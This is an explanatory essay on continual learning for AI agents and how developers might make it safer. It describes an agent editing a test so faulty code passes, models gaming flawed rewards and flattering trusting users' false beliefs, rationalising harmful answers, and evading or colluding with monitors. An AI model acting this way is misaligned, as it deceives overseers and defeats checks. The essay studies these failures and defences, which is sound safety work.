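Open-weight models, however, make weight updates more likely. A company that rents a closed model can write notes for it but needs the developer's permission to change its weights, whereas it can train an open model however it likes. Cursor built Composer 2.5 on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese developer Moonshot (Cursor, *Composer 2.5*). *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* (2026) reports that Composer 2.5 rivals Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 at coding for a fraction of the price. We don't know how much of that performance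 comes from live user feedback. Still, a company with many users no longer needs to train a model from scratch to learn from them, and closed developers may have to let customers train their models in a similar way or lose business.

Some start-ups are also developing models that learn by updating their weights. Jessy Lin, who led the work on sparse memory fine-tuning, is now at Engram, which aims to train a customer's changing circumstances into the model itself, according to Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning*. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, has founded Oak Lab with Khurram Javed to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable." Sequoia is an investment firm and its guests have companies to promote, so these interviews are better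 evidence of what people are working on than of what will work.

### Learning inside the company, snapshots outside

A developer could let its internal agents update their weights every day and sell only frozen snapshots. The training data would be the company's own code and experiments, which would avoid most of the privacy problem. Everyone at the company would be working towards related goals, so one shared model could learn from all of them, and engineers could report odd behaviour directly. The developer could test a snapshot for several weeks before selling it, while the internal version kept learning.

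In the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, a leading developer updates its best model's weights daily by early 2027. There is no public evidence that any developer does so for a general-purpose model. One respondent to Aether's survey thought developers' internal agents might already share a lot through code and skill files.

If developers use continual weight updates internally first, product launches will be a poor guide to what they have built. Customers will see a series of fixed models and might conclude that weight updates have failed. Meanwhile, the agents with the most access to a developer's research could be the ones that differ most from any tested version.

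### How likely is each approach?

The percentages below are rough judgements based on this evidence. Except in the last row, each is the chance that by the end of 2029 at least one leading developer will routinely use the approach in a general-purpose agent it sells.

| Approach | Chance | What would change the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Notes, skills and code | Over 95%, since developers already use it | Serious harm from stored lessons that tests failed to catch |
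| Long contexts, with summaries | Over 95%, for the same reason | A much cheaper way to store the same experience |
| Trained caches, such as cartridges, that carry lessons between sessions | 35% | Training one in seconds instead of half an hour |
| An adapter or private model that keeps learning from one company's work | 60% | Slower model releases would raise it, and leaks or repeated loss of refusals would lower it |
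| Shared weights that update from use at least weekly | 45% | A large model that keeps its skills and safety training through hundreds of updates |
| Separate live weights for each ordinary consumer | 15% | Much cheaper training and serving, and updates that need only a few examples |
| Weight-updating agents inside a leading developer | 65% | Disclosure by developers, or evidence that text works just as well for their own research |

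Developers will most likely combine several of these approaches. An agent would write down lessons as notes, and its developer would train some of them into a later version, which it would test before release. For the billing agent, notes would probably be enough for years, because each company's invoice rules are short and change often. The developer of a coding product with millions of users has more reason to update the model's weights, since the same mistakes recur across many customers and one improvement helps all of them.

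Any estimate for the hardest research would be little more than a guess. Researchers could test Byrnes's claim by filtering one subject out of a capable model's training data and then giving the model textbooks on that subject. If the model used them to prove something new, text would look far more promising for research than he expects. If it failed, larger models might still succeed, so they would have to repeat the test as models grew.

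## How can a developer make a learning system safer?

A developer can apply safety measures before the agent learns from an experience, during the update, or afterwards. Researchers have tested some of these measures, mostly one at a time and on small models. Nobody appears to have tested a full set of them on an agent that learned from real customers for months.

### Holding back a lesson

The earliest protection is to keep the agent from learning from its worst outputs. Researchers in AI control, who study how to use a model safely even if it may be working against its developer, have a method called resampling. A monitor reads each output before it takes effect, and the system discards any output the monitor flags and asks the agent for another. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* proposes delaying weight updates, which would extend this method to learning because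 the agent would train only on approved outputs.

Suppose the billing agent edits the test for double charging so that faulty code passes. The monitor rejects the edit, the agent tries again and reports the fault, and only the second attempt becomes training data. According to the essay, this method should not greatly reduce the agent's abilities, but the essay reports no trial.

Choosing the monitor is harder when the agent learns. A developer might use a weaker, trusted model. The essay recommends keeping that model's weights fixed and giving it little access to the agent's memories, because reading them could make it less trustworthy. The monitor's scores must also stay hidden from the agent, so that the agent can't learn to evade the monitor.

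The alternative is a monitor as capable as the agent, which the developer can't fully trust either. If the two share a memory that people can't read, they could use it to cooperate against the developer. Without access to that memory, the monitor has less information than the agent it checks. One respondent to Aether's survey suggested giving the monitor read-only access, so it could learn from the memory but not leave messages there.

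Training on harmless maths problems weakened LLaMA2-7B's refusals, and checking single outputs wouldn't have prevented this. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues warn in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* that the training data alone may not reveal that a narrow update will cause broad misbehaviour. So a developer has to test the updated model as well as inspect its training data.

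### Rules for the notes

Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, argue that a company should govern an agent's memory like any other store of sensitive data. Their rules cover who may write to the memory, which tasks may retrieve from it, where entries came from, and when they expire. The table applies rules like these to the note about the twelve out-of-date tests and shows the evidence from earlier experiments.

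| Rule | For the billing note | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Permission to write | A maintainer must approve any note about skipping tests | Checks at writing caught single, openly harmful entries but often missed harmful combinations |
| Source and date | "Confirmed by a maintainer in March" | Marking a memory as unverified reduced wrongful approvals but didn't end them |
| Scope | Only the old-invoices folder of the billing project | Separate skills helped when the system knew the kind of task, but agents overapplied even narrow notes |
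| Expiry | Review after 90 days | A memory that kept only recent items led to fewer unsafe replies, but the experiment didn't test expiry dates |
| Separation of users | Other companies' agents can't search it | None of the experiments isolated this rule |
| Verified rollback | Delete the note and everything written from it, then test the agent | Agents stopped revealing a deleted secret once the system removed or rebuilt every summary that used it |

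The most dependable rules are those an ordinary program can enforce, such as a block on searching another company's notes. Hooks in Claude Code work this way. Deleting notes automatically on an expiry date can remove a warning that is still correct, so a review date is better for a note about a dangerous fault.

To check that a rollback worked, the developer can ask the agent questions it could answer only with the deleted material, and give it tasks where the deleted lesson would change its behavior.

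### Notes first, weights later

People expect an assistant to remember a preference tomorrow, follow a changed policy next week, and keep the abilities its developer tested last month. Abbas and colleagues argue that developers shouldn't meet all these needs by changing the weights. They propose moving a lesson through stages:

1. The system puts new information in a memory that somebody can correct or delete without retraining the model.
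2. The developer watches how the agent uses it.
3. If the pattern proves stable, the developer may train it into the weights, in updates that are less frequent than changes to the memory.
4. Regression tests check that each update hasn't broken anything that worked before.

The paper makes a conceptual argument and reports no experiments. It also doesn't specify how much use makes a lesson stable. As with pre-release tests, *n* uses without a mistake give about 95% confidence that the error rate is below 3/*n*, if later uses resemble the earlier ones. Showing a rate below 1% would take 300 correct uses. A lesson that comes up twice a month would need more than twelve years to reach that number, so it would stay a note, which adds little overhead because the agent rarely has to load it.

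The developer also has to check that the note caused the good results. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* separates four conditions: the store still holds the memory, the agent can find it, the agent uses it, and using it changes the outcome. If no session has retrieved a note, the developer doesn't yet have evidence that it is ready to be trained into the weights, even if nothing has gone wrong since it was written.

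The billing lesson shows why it helps to wait before training a lesson into the weights. Ignoring the twelve tests was right from March until September, when the company brought back the old format for one customer. A developer that had trained the lesson into the weights in June would then have had to undo it. The more general habit of reading a project's history before deciding that a failing test is out of date was useful throughout, so it is a better candidate for the weights.

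After the third stage, the same lesson may exist both as a note and in the weights. According to *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents*, existing mixed systems leave open which copy should prevail when the two conflict and where to reverse a mistake. At a minimum, the developer would need a record of which notes went into which update.

### Learning by rewriting a prompt

Reinforcement learning can teach a model to exploit a flaw in the reward without leaving any readable account of the trick. Biddulph and Carroll (2026), in *Prompt optimization makes misalignment legible*, keep the weights fixed and improve the model's written instructions instead. They use GEPA, the method that forgot most of its finance lessons in an earlier comparison. It works like this:

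1. A model attempts some tasks with its current instructions, and a reward function scores the answers.
2. A second model, the optimiser, sees the tasks, answers and rewards, and proposes better instructions.
3. The system repeats the process and keeps the instructions that score best.

Anything the optimiser learns has to go into the instructions, so a person can read it there.

Biddulph and Carroll tested this with three deliberately flawed rewards, including one for agreeing with the false beliefs of trusting users. The optimised instructions for that reward told the model to look in its memory for signs of how each user treats advice. The model was to call the belief a delusion if the user consulted professionals or checked facts, and to confirm it as true if the user followed advice without review. Models trained with reinforcement learning on the same reward very rarely mentioned in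 their reasoning that they were sorting users by trust.

In all three settings, instructions that led to frequent cheating usually described the cheating, and they did so more consistently than the reasoning of models trained with reinforcement learning. The researchers had chosen tasks where a model could cheat without reasoning about it, which made cheating harder to spot in the reasoning. When they had a language model delete the parts of the instructions that described cheating, cheating generally fell, and performance on the real task improved.

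The main limitation is that in two of the three settings, no set of instructions led to as much reward as reinforcement learning. Showing the optimiser examples from a model already trained with reinforcement learning closed part of the gap, even when the examples left out that model's reasoning. A developer could therefore use the method to investigate what a trained model has learned, though the instructions may leave some of it out.

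The method can also miss cheating that the model already did before optimisation, because the instructions don't need to mention it. In an early version of one task, the model was supposed to criticise its own work but often didn't, and the new instructions didn't reveal this. Deleting the obvious description of a trick sometimes left phrases that still encouraged it indirectly. Anyone who can corrupt the rewards could also steer the optimiser, although people could still inspect the instructions it produced.

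One proposal is to keep the most safety-critical lessons in text and train the rest into the weights. The billing agent's rules for releasing code that fails a test would stay in its instructions, while training would make it a faster programmer. Nobody appears to have tested this division. It is also hard to tell which lessons are safety-critical, since ordinary maths problems turned out to affect refusals. The developer would still have to test whether the weight updates affect safety.

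### Testing each weight update

An update gate is a set of tests that a new version must pass before it replaces the current one. Cursor already uses a gate in its five-hour training cycle. Abbas and colleagues recommend repeating a fixed set of tests after every update and adding a fresh set of unfamiliar cases. They also propose a simple measure of drift. Let g_t(x) be the type of action that version *t* takes on request *x*, such as answering, refusing, referring the request to a person or authorising a payment. Then

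D = Pr[g_t(x) ≠ g_{t+1}(x)]

is the share of requests on which the new version acts differently. If it does so on 40 of 5,000 test requests, D is 0.8%, and a reviewer can read all 40. Some of the changes may be improvements. The measure misses changes within one type of action, so a model that still answers an invoice question but now gives the wrong account code adds nothing to D. The developer has to score correctness separately.

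A gate also has to weigh benefits against risks. Abbas and colleagues would set a maximum probability for each kind of severe failure,

p_k ≤ ε_k,

and compare versions on usefulness and cost only if they meet every limit. An update that exceeded the limit for leaking customer records would fail, however much faster it made the agent. The limits should hold for each group of people the system affects, because a low average can hide a group that suffers most of the failures. The paper also argues that the company running the system shouldn't set the limits alone, since looser ones make its product easier to approve.

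Rare failures take many tests to rule out. By the same 3/*n* rule, showing that a failure happens less than once in 10,000 requests takes about 30,000 tests with no failures. A developer on Cursor's schedule would have to repeat those tests every five hours. Requiring a separate check before any irreversible action may be more practical, and the check would still apply if a bad update got through.

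Some bad updates would probably still get past the gate. Suppose a developer makes 1,750 updates a year, 5% of them are harmful, and the gate stops 95% of the harmful ones. About four harmful updates would still reach users each year, so the developer would also need monitoring and saved snapshots.

Limiting how far an update can move a model from the tested version may keep a bad lesson from spreading to other tasks. Soligo and colleagues (2026) found in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* that a model that misbehaves broadly fits narrow training data better than one that misbehaves only on the narrow task, and is more robust to disturbance. This helps explain why training tends to produce broad misbehaviour. When they penalised KL divergence from the original model, the model could learn the narrow behaviour instead. It still learns to misbehave on the narrow task,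 but its behaviour elsewhere may stay the same.

Another idea is to apply a limit while the agent works. The learning agent writes its output token by token, and the system adds up its KL divergence from the tested snapshot:

Σ_i D_KL(π_t ‖ π₀ at token i) ≤ B.

If the total exceeds the budget B, the tested snapshot takes over. Training under this rule might teach the agent to depart from the snapshot only where its new lessons matter most. But a single important decision can stay within a small budget. The billing agent's reversal on the double-charging test had a divergence of only about 4.5, so a budget of 5 could allow it. This idea also appears to be untested.

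### Repeating character training

Character training teaches a model to behave consistently, often according to a written constitution. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* suggests that developers might require this training to continue for models whose weights change during deployment. The essay cites Jackson and colleagues (2026) and describes a similar, hypothetical protocol in which a model gets a small amount of character training every day before its developer redeploys it. It gives no results for this protocol.

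Several experiments make the idea plausible. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* reports that training on a few hundred harmless examples restored good behaviour in a model with emergent misalignment. Character training beforehand also helps. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026), researchers rewarded a model for beneficial traits and then trained it to give bad medical advice. Its scores on three broader alignment tests fell by only 0.07 to 0.16, and it was damaged less than a model without the earlier training.

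These tests involved a single round of harmful training. The evidence is less encouraging for a deployed agent, which might have a reason to misbehave every day. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) taught gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, a constitution with rules such as avoiding harm and never gaming an evaluation. They then rewarded it for answering harmful requests rewritten as maths problems.

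The original model's rate of seriously harmful answers rose from 8% to 82% within 60 steps of training. The character-trained models had reached 60% by then and were about level with the original after 120 steps. When the researchers kept rewarding answers that followed the constitution on some of the other prompts, the rate still reached 65%. In a second experiment, the models trained on coding tasks where they could earn rewards by cheating. Adding constitution training didn't reduce the cheating.

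Character training also changed how the models misbehaved. When the character-trained models gave harmful answers, they first argued 92% of the time that their rules didn't apply, for example because a shiv was "just a small weapon." The original model did this 34% of the time. Monitors also caught a smaller share of the character-trained models' cheating on coding tasks. Repeated character training might therefore leave some faults in place and make them harder to spot.

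The protection may have little to do with the values taught. Khursheed and colleagues found that character training without the rule against harm slowed the learning of harmful answers about as much as training with it. In *Context Awareness*, even humorous and poetic characters made one small model less likely to give critically misaligned answers after corrupting training, though the results for another model were more mixed.

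Khursheed and colleagues rewarded bad behaviour much more consistently than most customers would, and they mixed the constitution training into the harmful training instead of adding it after each update. A daily routine of constitution training could therefore work better than it did in their experiment. But if the agent keeps being rewarded for cheating in its job, the developer should fix the reward first, as Cursor did with Composer.

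### What overseers could gain

Continual learning could also make some safety work easier. A monitor that can read an agent's notes sees what the agent has kept from earlier sessions as well as its current reasoning and actions. A commenter on *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* suggested that what an agent chooses to remember may be harder to fake than what it says, and so may reveal more about its values. That advantage could weaken if the agent learned that reviewers were reading its notes. Researchers would have to test whether the notes reflect what guides the agent's behaviour.

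Developers could also correct faults faster. Today, a developer that finds a problem in a released model often adds a line to its standing instructions. The essay suggests that quickly retraining the model on the new situation could be a more robust fix, but warns that a method that teaches skills well may not teach good values equally well.

An agent that keeps a record of its past actions could give a fuller account of them. Some developers train models to confess to bad behaviour after a task. But at OpenAI, at least, the system removes a model's reasoning from its context once it has answered, so the model may no longer have the information it needs to explain what it did. If the billing agent kept a detailed record of the session in which it changed a test, it could say months later whether it had noticed the fault. Investigators could compare its account with the logs, since an agent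 with a full record might still be dishonest.

### Should safety researchers steer the field?

Some safety researchers want to give safer designs a head start, an approach called differential development. They would improve text memory until developers had little reason to move lessons into weights, or design memories that people can inspect and remove. The essay favours text-based learning for this reason. Companies that rely on readable notes may be slow to switch, so early work could have a lasting influence.

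The objection to improving text memory is that it also makes agents more capable. Reinforcement learning from human feedback made language models easier to control and safe enough for wide release, but it probably also sped up work on dangerous abilities. It is hard to say whether the world would have been safer without it. Better text memory could likewise help developers automate more jobs sooner, and they might add weight updates anyway.

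Most respondents to Aether's survey doubted that such work would advance safety more than capabilities. One argued that developers will use whichever method works better, and that a few safety researchers are unlikely to change the outcome because enough people are already looking for that method. Aether later revised its proposals substantially and doesn't know whether the doubts apply to the new ones. However, every respondent who answered the question thought more research to clarify continual learning would be valuable for safety.

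Work on verified deletion, source records and update gates seems easier to justify than work on making agents learn faster, because it would help whichever approach developers adopt. This safety work could still speed up deployment by making customers more willing to trust learning agents. A benchmark for how readable an agent's memory is might also influence developers, since they tend to improve what they can measure. But it could reward small improvements in how notes are worded while missing a move from storing what the agent learns in text to storing it in weights.
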